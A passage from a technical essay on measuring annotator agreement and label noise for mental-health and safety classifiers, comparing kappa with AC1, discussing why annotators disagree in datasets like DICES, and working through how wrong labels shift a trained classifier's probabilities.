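Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is flawed because it can be low when raw agreement is high. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* argues for AC1, using clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. The lowest of their four kappas was 0.565, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. The paper argues that low coefficients make clinicians lose confidence in measures that work well. This argument has some merit, because most safe messages are easy to recognise, and chance explains little of the agreement when two psychologists both mark a complaint about homework as safe.

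Vach and Gerke object that AC1 measures something different from kappa. If both annotators flag the same share of items, AC1's chance-agreement term, g, equals the rate at which annotators labeling independently would disagree, and this rate shrinks as a category becomes rarer. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the risky category becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Two annotators who each flag 40 of 1,000 messages at random would agree on about 92% of them, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.92. Vach and Gerke also construct a case in which two raters each label 90% of items "positive" and their "negative" items never overlap, which is the least agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

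*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) traces the dispute to the fact that chance agreement is never observed, so each coefficient derives it from an assumption about how people would label if they were not responding to the content in the same way. The paper also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did, an advantage when data are few and one category dominates. For a risk classifier, though, the main concern is whether annotators recognise the same dangerous messages. AC1 is a poor measure of that by itself, because annotators who flag messages at random can get an AC1 of 0.92.

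Verbal labels for agreement scores add to the confusion. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed a scale for kappa on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke advise against using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The scale would rate the agreement between the two random annotators as "almost perfect".

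### OpenAI's clinicians

In its October 2025 account of changes to ChatGPT, OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental-health situations. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. OpenAI does not report an agreement coefficient, a confidence interval, how many clinicians rated each reply, or what share of replies they found desirable.

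Without that share, the same percentages could correspond to very different levels of agreement beyond chance. If each clinician called half of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. The higher values are more likely because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this review, so undesirable replies were probably fairly common.

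The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Random rating errors that affect both models equally make a real difference look smaller, so modest agreement alone does not undermine this result. Modest agreement would be a more serious problem if a team used one clinician's rating of each reply as a training label.

### High agreement does not make labels correct

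Agreement between annotators is evidence that they apply a scheme consistently (reliability). Showing that the labels capture what they are supposed to capture (validity) requires separate evidence. James notes that annotators can reach high agreement with oversimplified or biased guidelines. Tight deadlines can also produce high agreement, because people under time pressure tend to rely on the same superficial cues.

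Suppose two annotators for the invented support chatbot both look only for explicit mentions of death or injury. They mark the message about finding a home for the dog as safe, along with every other indirect hint. They make the same errors, which raises their raw agreement. No coefficient could reveal the problem, because every coefficient uses only the annotators' labels.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three evaluators who classified the designs of 57 clinical trials as parallel, crossover or factorial. Raw agreement was 0.72, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23. The researchers use this case to recommend AC1 as the better measure. But they also report that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the parallel type, so part of the agreement came from a shared habit of choosing "parallel". The low kappa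 was a more useful warning of this problem than the high AC1, although the problem would not have shown up in kappa if the evaluators had all misclassified the same trials.

Language models can share mistakes too. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test of mental-health crisis detection, describes a post about fear of taking medication that GPT and Claude models both labelled as past self-harm. Clinicians found no crisis in the post. Agreement is better evidence of correctness when annotators are likely to make different mistakes, for example because they trained in different places and labelled without seeing each other's answers.

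### Expert agreement is not a ceiling

Developers often treat the rate of agreement between experts as the highest score a model can reach. If two professionals agree on 82% of messages, for example, developers would not expect a model to agree with the professionals more often than that.

Suppose two experts each mislabel 10% of items, with two possible labels and independent errors. Both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model that is always right would agree with each expert on 90% of items. A model with independent errors that agrees with each expert on only 82% is wrong on 10%. A team that took the experts' 82% agreement as the limit for the model would stop there and leave those errors in place.

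A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even when there is no single correct answer. If 70% of clinicians would call each message in a borderline set risky, two clinicians picked at random agree on 58% of the messages (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers "risky" agrees with a random clinician on 70%. The same can happen when two experts consistently apply different thresholds. If one psychologist flags 40 messages and a more cautious one flags the same 40 plus another 40, they disagree about 40 messages. A model that flags the first 40 and half of the others disagrees with each of them about only 20.

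In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators whose labels were partly random. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, a simple model trained on the combined labels had an average F1 of 0.67 and kappa of 0.35 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 and 0.16 against each other. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it learned the tendency behind their labels and applied it without the random variation.

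Richie and colleagues then varied how much the annotators differed, how random the annotators' labels and the model's answers were, and how much of the annotators' reasoning depended on information the model lacked. The model scored above the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations, including a realistic one in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators used. That limitation is more serious in practice, since a classifier that cannot recognise an indirect hint will perform worse than experts who can. Still, the researchers cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that scored above the agreement between annotators.

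Agreement between annotators does not set a maximum on a model's performance, but the two tend to rise together, which is partly why people still believe it does. In the first simulation, their correlation was 0.48. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect a weaker model, or at least a lower measured score.

Errors in the reference labels limit the score a perfect model can get. If the labels come from one expert who errs on 10% of items, a perfect model scores 90%. If they come from the majority vote of three such experts whose errors are independent, it scores 97.2%, because the vote is wrong only when at least two of them are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a proof that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. Shared mistakes would invalidate such a bound. If all the experts misread the same 10% of messages, a model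 that copies them scores 100% and a perfect model scores 90%.

### What a report of agreement should state

To interpret an agreement figure, readers need to know how many annotators labelled each item, how common each category was, and whether the labels were given before any discussion. A single coefficient can mislead, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement. Readers also need figures for each category, because agreement about safe messages can hide disagreement about dangerous ones. Byun and colleagues report both kappa and AC1 for every type of crisis.

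The uncertainty in an agreement estimate can be large even in a carefully run project. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) is not about safety, but it reports agreement in unusual detail. Three annotators labelled newspaper articles in pairs, with 40 articles per pair. The pooled kappa was 0.74, but the pairs had kappas of 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90, a spread that the pooled figure alone would not have shown. The 95% interval for the lowest pair ran from 0.16 to 0.73, so 40 articles were too few to tell whether those two annotators agreed slightly or substantially.

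Rare categories widen kappa's confidence interval even in large samples. For the two sets of 1,000 messages, a standard large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.34 to 0.62 for the kappa of 0.48 and 0.90 to 0.94 for the kappa of 0.92. A full report of the first set could read: "Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 messages, and each flagged 40. They agreed on 960 messages, but both flagged only 20 of the 60 that at least one flagged. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.62)."

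## Why annotators disagree: mistakes, unclear rules and different values

An agreement coefficient measures how much annotators disagree but not why, and a team needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple and Harvard distinguish three sources of disagreement. An annotator may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly. The policy may be ambiguous. Or annotators may understand the task and the policy's wording in the same way but disagree about what is harmful.

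### The same label for different reasons

Suppose two annotators for the invented support chatbot mark the message about finding a home for the dog as "at risk", and a third marks it as safe. The third annotator could have any of these reasons:

| Source | Why the annotator chose "safe" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Read too quickly and missed the hint | Correct the label, retrain the annotator and check more of their work |
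| Unclear rule | Took "indicates present danger" to require an explicit statement | Rewrite the rule with examples and relabel similar messages |
| Different values | Saw the hint, but thinks that wrongly treating someone as suicidal is worse than missing a vague hint | Decide openly whose view the policy should follow, or keep both labels |

The label is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell whether the disagreement came from a mistake, an unclear rule or different values. A majority vote overrules the annotator in each case, which corrects a careless error but leaves an unclear rule unchanged and discards a considered objection.

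The sources of disagreement are harder to separate in the other two messages. An annotator might flag "I'm drowning in work" by mistake, or on purpose because they think any sign of strain deserves an offer of help. An annotator who flags "I was suicidal in my twenties, and therapy got me through it" may have overlooked the word "present" in the policy, or may believe that a past crisis is a lasting danger. The team could add a sentence about past crises to the policy, but it would have to choose between bothering people who have recovered and missing some who are relapsing. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a rule often requires such a choice between values.

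The same difficulty arises with experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health messages on eight factors, after a 90-minute calibration session. Agreement was poor on every factor, and the ratings diverged more for replies about suicide than for those about ADHD. The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a reply conveyed the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

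Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict of values that better measurement could not resolve. But a rule stating whether a reply needs an explicit reminder would probably have removed most of the gap, so the rubric was also unclear. Whoever wrote that rule would then have had to settle the conflict. The way the researchers read the scores also weakens their claim that each psychiatrist followed a coherent philosophy. They describe 5 as the best score on every factor. The stricter psychiatrist averaged about 4.7 and 4.8 on the two harm factors, which on that scale means seeing the least harm, but the researchers conclude that this psychiatrist saw the most.

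Disagreement also depends on how a project sets the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators judge the same AI replies twice, once by scoring each reply and once by choosing the better of two. Overall agreement was similar, but the items that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Only two people judged each item, so chance explains some of the difference, but a disputed text may not be ambiguous in itself. The set-up also affects language models' judgments. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared within a full set of rules than when it appeared alone.

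A project can identify the source of a disagreement more easily if it collects more than labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. If two annotators cite different guidelines for the message about the dog, the policy probably needs a rule about which guideline takes priority. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes discussions in which annotators who disagree about a case write a general guideline for similar cases, instead of only settling the label. They can agree on such a guideline even if their values still differ.

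### Inferring an annotator's rules from labels

Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer the reasons from a project's existing labels. Their annotator policy model is a small, readable model that predicts one annotator's labels. They build it in three steps.

The researchers used GPT-4o to list safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a public dataset of user prompts and AI replies. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped related entries, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition", which left 483 concepts.

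A second model compares each text's meaning with that of each concept and marks about ten concepts as present. The marks record only what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so differences between two annotators' models should come from how the annotators judge the concepts.

**Fit a model to each annotator.** One version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts that are present:

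p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃

Here c is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is a starting value. No weight can be negative, so a concept can make a text look more dangerous but never safer. The other version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts. A text counts as unsafe if it matches any rule.

For example, suppose one psychologist's model has b = −3 and a weight of 2 for both "arranging care for a pet" and "a fixed date". The message about the dog contains both concepts, so s = 1 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73. If a colleague's model is the same except that the pet concept has a weight of 0, s = −1 and the probability is 0.27. Comparing the models shows that the psychologists disagree about how much the pet concept matters, which can't be learned from their labels alone.

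Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models. They report accuracy above 80%, but in their detailed results it ranged from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rule lists matched only 47% to 78% of the replies that the annotator had flagged in BeaverTails, and 48% to 62% in WildGuardMix. The absence of a rule from an annotator's list is therefore weak evidence that the annotator does not follow it.

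In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. In another test, they took a text that an annotator had flagged, used the fitted model to find the concepts responsible, and had GPT-4o remove them with as few changes as possible. If the annotator then labeled the text safe, the concepts had probably influenced the original label. The fitted models' predictions matched the annotators' new labels for most edited texts. The test is imperfect because some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional, while others made instructions vaguer, which could change the label regardless of which concept the model had identified.

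### What the DICES raters disagreed about

The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES, a Google dataset on chatbot safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, recruited in the United States from a range of age and ethnic groups, labelled every conversation, whereas most projects use three to five raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues later excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The dataset also contains a label from trust-and-safety experts, Google specialists who write safety guidelines and oversee evaluations.

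Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts for DICES that included behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted a rule list to each rater's labels and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters flagged conversations in which the user had written something harmful but the chatbot had replied safely, although the task was to judge the reply. The researchers classify this as a mistake. Their analysis covers all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded, so careless work may explain some of these mistakes.

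Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to an unclear policy, but they could equally reflect different values, since a rater may believe that failing to challenge a hateful remark amounts to accepting it. The fitted models identify which replies raters treat differently but not why, so the researchers had to supply the explanation.

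The researchers also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. Millennial raters objected when the chatbot responded kindly to a user who argued that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older raters were more accepting. Such patterns can rest on very few conversations, and the researchers do not claim that age or any other characteristic causes the difference.

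### Experts against the crowd

In *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024), Wang, Díaz and colleagues at Google compared the experts' labels with the crowd's majority vote. The two differed on 119 of the 350 conversations, or 34%.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd flagged only 40% of the replies that the experts flagged as unsafe. The other 60% are unsafe replies that the crowd missed if the experts are right, or false alarms if the crowd is right. In the examples from Oesterling and colleagues, raters flagged replies that the experts accepted, which is the less common kind of disagreement.

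Random error by individual raters is an unlikely explanation. In *Annotation alignment* (2024), Movva, Koh and Pierson randomly split the DICES raters in half and found that the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. Another crowd recruited in the same way would therefore probably give similar average ratings.

Knowledge of company policy explains part of the gap. Crowd and expert labels correlated at 0.66 for harmful content but only 0.39 for violations of policy-specific guidelines. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled the reply unsafe because of bias, while 70 of 104 raters called it safe. Yet the experts accepted the evasive replies and follow-up questions in the examples from Oesterling and colleagues, so a rater could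 not easily have guessed which such replies they would reject. As Movva and colleagues point out, Google did not release the raters' guidelines in full. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the crowd misapplied a rule or never received it.

### What annotators write about images

Annotators' written comments are more direct evidence of why they disagree. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses 5,372 comments on 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The 637 annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which describes the dataset, reports a reliability of only 0.24.

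The annotators' comments show all three sources of disagreement. Some annotators judged the prompt, although the instructions were to prioritise the image. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others saw only a technical fault, and the instructions did not cover image quality. The question about harm to others did not specify who the others were. Annotators also raised moral objections that fit none of the categories. For one image, whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, all the Black annotators who rated it called it safe and all the others called it unsafe.

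The comments are an uneven sample because a third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each. They are still useful in a pilot, where a few remarks about distorted faces would be enough to show that the instructions need a rule about image quality.

### The case for preserving disagreement

Many researchers argue that projects should keep differing labels instead of reducing them to one. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, this perspectivist view holds that disagreement reflects diverse annotators, ambiguous tasks and different contexts, so developers should preserve and model it. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) likewise proposes using the crowd's disagreement in the DICES dataset instead of trying to reduce it.

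The argument assumes that the question has no single correct answer. This is plausible when annotators judge whether a joke is offensive, but much less so when they check whether a reply contains a helpline number. Low agreement alone doesn't show that the assumption holds, because mistakes and unclear rules also lower agreement. Sometimes only one side of a split vote is right. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) note in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that members of a targeted minority may recognise coded language that most annotators miss. Keeping their labels then matters because they may be correct, and a majority vote would teach the classifier that the coded insult is safe.

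Annotators must also represent the people the classifier affects. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that gender and race helped explain polarised labels in four datasets, including two versions of DICES. But in the two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some of the polarisation did not fit any possible grouping of the annotators. The researchers estimate that a reliable analysis needs up to 20 annotators per comment. Even with many annotators, group membership may reveal little about an individual. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in DICES. Movva and colleagues found that individual DICES annotators' agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group of the same race and gender as across all annotators.

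Many projects cannot test this premise. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half report nothing about who the annotators were. The people most affected by a crisis classifier are those in crisis. Even if three psychologists are representative of their profession, their disagreements are not a sample of what patients want.

The last part of the argument is that the classifier should reflect the views of those affected. Unlike a survey, which can report that 30% of people object to something, a chatbot has to either show the helpline or not. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group leads to a flag. This can only make the classifier stricter. It would flag the image with the racial slur because other annotators objected, overriding the Black annotators,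 whom the slur targets. Preserving every vote does not settle whose view should prevail when groups want opposite things.

### The case for one stated policy

The opposing argument is that a classifier enforces a policy that a company has adopted and is responsible for, so labels should follow that policy. An annotator who thinks the invented policy is wrong to treat a past crisis as safe should tell the people who wrote it, but still label such messages as safe. If annotators label by their own convictions, the trained classifier will enforce a mixture of rules that nobody chose. It could then treat two people who send nearly the same message differently because different annotators labelled the training examples most similar to each message.

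A written policy also lets patients, clinicians and regulators object to a particular sentence and demand a change, which they cannot do with the private standards of a hundred annotators. When every annotator is supposed to apply the same rule, each disagreement is a reason to look for a labeling error or a gap in the policy.

Under this argument, people have different values, but policy writers settle those differences when they write the policy. The argument is vulnerable at this step because the writers may never have consulted the people affected, and consistent labels cannot make up for that.

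### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tasks. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one view set out in guidelines. Disagreement in prescriptive data is a fault in the labels or the guidelines. In descriptive data it may be the information the project wanted, although mistakes are hard to separate from it.

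Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15. Asking annotators to apply criteria therefore did not raise agreement without detailed guidelines. The guidelines presumably did not change the annotators' values, so the higher agreement shows that people can set their own views aside. It does not show that the guidelines were right.

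Descriptive labels are useful when a team wants to learn which messages divide people, how users would react to a classifier's decisions, or what a new policy should contain. Prescriptive labels are better for training a classifier that will enforce the policy. The support chatbot's team could use both. They could first ask clinicians and people who have been through a crisis how they would want the chatbot to respond, then write the policy, and then collect training labels under it.

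Disagreement is harder to interpret when a project mixes descriptive and prescriptive labeling without saying so. DICES recruited raters for the diversity of their views, as a descriptive project would, but also asked them about policy violations, which is a prescriptive question. A disputed label in DICES could therefore reflect a legitimate opinion or a misapplied rule.

Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every case, and clinical policies often leave the hardest cases to professional judgment. For the message about the dog, the team could add a rule that arranging care for a pet by a fixed date counts as "at risk", which would make labels more consistent but leave less room for clinical judgment. Or it could define "at risk" as whatever qualified clinicians would flag. If 70% of them would flag the message, a label of 0.7 fits that definition more accurately than "at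 risk" or "not at risk", and a classifier can be trained on it.

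## What wrong labels do to a trained classifier

Even careful annotators assign some labels that contradict the policy. The damage to the classifier depends on how many wrong labels there are and which messages have them.

### Three kinds of label noise

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions of label noise, which differ in what determines the chance of a wrong label.

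| Noise | Chance of a wrong label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same for every message | An annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button |
| Class-dependent | Depends on the true category | Annotators miss 10% of risky messages and flag 1% of safe ones |
| Content-dependent | Depends on the true category and the text | Annotators miss most indirect hints but almost no explicit threats |

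With two categories, the miss rate a and the false-flag rate b fully describe class-dependent noise. Random noise is the special case where a and b are equal. Under content-dependent noise, which researchers usually call instance-dependent, each text has its own a and b.

Labeling errors in real datasets mostly depend on the content of each item. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses hypothesis testing to prove that the noise in a real dataset is unlikely to depend on the category alone. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupts the same dataset ten times with uniform noise and ten times with content-dependent noise from a language model. The uniform noise hit all items about equally often, while the content-dependent noise repeatedly hit the same items, which were also the ones a trained classifier was least certain about.

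### When 1% of labels are wrong

In the invented chatbot example, 100 of the 10,000 messages come from people at risk. Annotators miss 10% of those messages and wrongly flag 1% of the rest.

| | At risk | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "at risk" | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Labelled "safe" | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |

Only 109 labels (1.1%) are wrong, but 99 of them are among the 189 "at risk" labels. As a result, 52% of the classifier's training examples of risk are safe messages. Safe messages labeled "at risk" outnumber risky messages labeled safe because there are 99 safe messages for every risky one.

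If half of the messages in the training set were risky, the larger problem with the same annotators' labels would instead be missed risks. Of 10,000 labels, 4,550 would be "at risk", and only 50 of those would be wrong. Of the 5,450 messages labelled "safe", 500, or 9%, would be risky.

### From the true probability to the learned one

Let p be the probability that a message with a given text is at risk, and q the probability that an annotator labels it "at risk". An annotator can arrive at that label in two ways. Either the message is risky and the annotator catches it, with probability (1 − a)p, or the message is safe and the annotator wrongly flags it, with probability b(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

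q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

Cross-entropy training moves the classifier's output towards q, the share of annotators who would flag the message. With enough data, the classifier learns q instead of p, the true probability that the message is at risk. In the example, q = 0.89p + 0.01, so the classifier gives 0.455 to a message with a true probability of 0.5, and 0.90 to a message that is certainly at risk.

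These label errors also change the right threshold. A team that wants to flag every message more likely to be risky than safe should set the threshold at 0.455. If it keeps 0.5, it flags only messages with a true probability of risk above 0.55. At low thresholds, the classifier flags too many messages instead. A threshold of 0.02 flags every message with a true probability above about 0.011, little more than half the level the team intended.

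If a + b is less than 1, q rises whenever p does, so the order of the messages stays the same. Class-dependent noise then leaves the AUROC of a well-trained classifier intact, and a new threshold corrects its decisions. If a + b equals 1, annotators flag risky and safe messages equally often. If it is above 1, they flag safe messages more often, and the classifier learns to rank those as riskier. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the condition that a + b is less than 1 for every individual text, since labels can be informative on average and still useless for some kinds of message.

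In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) produced such a reversal with two-choice questions about everyday physics. They simulated three annotators who were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time and who each labelled part of the data, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. A Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters could learn the task, so it also learned the reversal. It scored 78% after training on correct labels and 26% after training on the noisy ones. The version with 80 million parameters stayed near 50% in both cases.

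### Why content-dependent errors do the most harm

In another version of the example, the totals are still 10 misses and 99 false flags, but the errors are concentrated in two kinds of message. Of the 100 risky messages, 12 are indirect hints, like the one about finding a home for the dog, and all 10 misses are among them. Another 400 messages are safe metaphors like "I'm drowning in work", and all 99 false flags fall on those.

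| Group of messages | Labelled "at risk", errors spread evenly within each category | Labelled "at risk", errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 88 explicit risky messages | 90% | 100% |
| 12 indirect hints | 90% | 17% |
| 400 alarming metaphors | 1% | 25% |
| 9,500 other safe messages | 1% | 0% |

A classifier that can tell these groups apart learns the shares in the last column. It gives metaphors higher scores than hidden plans, so any threshold low enough to catch the hidden plans also flags all the metaphors. Having the same annotators label ten times as many messages would not change the shares.

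*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, a 2025 paper, divides a classifier's error into the part that comes from learning with limited data, which shrinks as data grow, and the gap between the labels and the truth, which more labels from the same source cannot close. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to separate hate speech from merely offensive tweets. Its F1, averaged over the categories, was 75 with the original labels and 57 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both the labelling model and the classifier did worst on rare categories. Umansky and colleagues saw a similar effect with human labellers: the activists' consistent caution about flagging comments passed to the model trained on their labels.

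Clinical labels can easily contain such patterns. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined ScAN, a set of 12,759 hospital notes labelled for suicidal thoughts and attempts. One trained annotator labelled the notes, and a physician independently reviewed 330 of them. Of the passages labelled as present suicidal thoughts, 27.8% refer to the past, the same difficulty raised by "I was suicidal in my twenties". Developers of a companion system also merged the label "unsure" with "negative", which turned doubt about a patient's intent into a confident negative.

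Garg and colleagues predict that a model trained on these labels would overflag mentions of past crises, though they trained no classifier and do not call the labels wrong. The prediction is plausible because one annotator's reading of a rule affects every similar passage, so there are no opposite errors to cancel it out.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If a team knows a and b, it can use them to adjust the loss during training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) lists this method, loss correction, among the classical remedies for noise and cites a 2017 paper by Patrini and colleagues. In its simplest form, the classifier still produces p, but the training program converts p to q with the formula above and compares q with the label. The loss for a message labelled "at risk" becomes −log q. After training, the team uses p without the conversion.

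The correction weakens the push from labels that are probably mistakes. Suppose an annotator flagged a complaint about homework, and the classifier gives it a p of 0.001. In ordinary training, the loss is 6.9 and the label pushes the raw score up with a strength of almost 1. With the correction, q is 0.0109, the loss is 4.5 and the push is only 0.08, because the correction accounts for annotators flagging 1% of safe messages. For the message about the dog, with a p of 0.15, the push falls only from 0.85 to 0.79.

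Estimating a and b is difficult. Ghiasvand and colleagues point out that such methods usually need either a set of clean labels or strong assumptions about the noise. Small errors in the estimates matter when risk is rare. In the example, annotators flag 1.89% of messages, and with the correct b of 1%, the formula gives the true base rate of 1%. If the team believes that b is 0.5%, it calculates a base rate of about 1.6%, and if it believes that b is 1.5%, it calculates 0.4%. Measuring b to within half a percentage point takes trusted labels for about 1,500 safe messages. Estimating a is harder because 10,000 messages contain only 100 risky ones. Even with trusted labels for every message, the estimate of a is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

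Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, REALM, does not need clean labels because it estimates each annotator's reliability during training. On the physics questions, it raised the large model's accuracy from 26% to 76%. Its estimates showed which annotators were more reliable but did not recover their error rates. The annotator who was right 90% of the time scored only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect expert.

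Even with exact values of a and b, the correction would not fix the concentrated errors. It changes the hints' 17% to 18% and the metaphors' 25% to 27%, which leaves them in the wrong order. In tests on images and tables, Islam and colleagues likewise found that two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed under some content-dependent noise but not under a comparable amount of noise from unreliable raters. For text, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) report in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that noise-handling methods did not always help BERT, an early language model, and sometimes made it worse.

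### What researchers found before 2025

Early results suggested that wrong labels barely affect neural networks. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) cites a 2017 experiment in which networks performed well even with 100 noisy labels for every original one. If the noisy labels are spread evenly over ten categories, each category receives about 10 of the 100, and the original label brings the correct one to about 11. The correct category is still the most common, and a network with enough data can detect the difference.

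Later work showed that networks learn general patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels afterwards. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* traces this finding to a 2020 paper, and newer image experiments agree with it. In *Planning to Learn* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits with 30% of the labels flipped gave the wrong labels less probability at first, then more and more for the rest of training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), image models that had gone through their data 40 times reproduced between 99.3% and 100% of the wrong labels. Stopping training early therefore limits the damage from scattered errors, but it helps less against a consistent error, because the network can learn that error early as a general pattern.

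Text experiments soon showed that random noise is a limited test of how classifiers handle wrong labels. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) added label noise only to texts with a certain feature, such as containing the word "Reuters" or being very long. The same classifier was much less accurate under this noise than under random noise. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Zhu and colleagues found that BERT withstood artificial noise but did substantially worse under realistic noise that depended on the text's content.

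### Recent experiments with added noise

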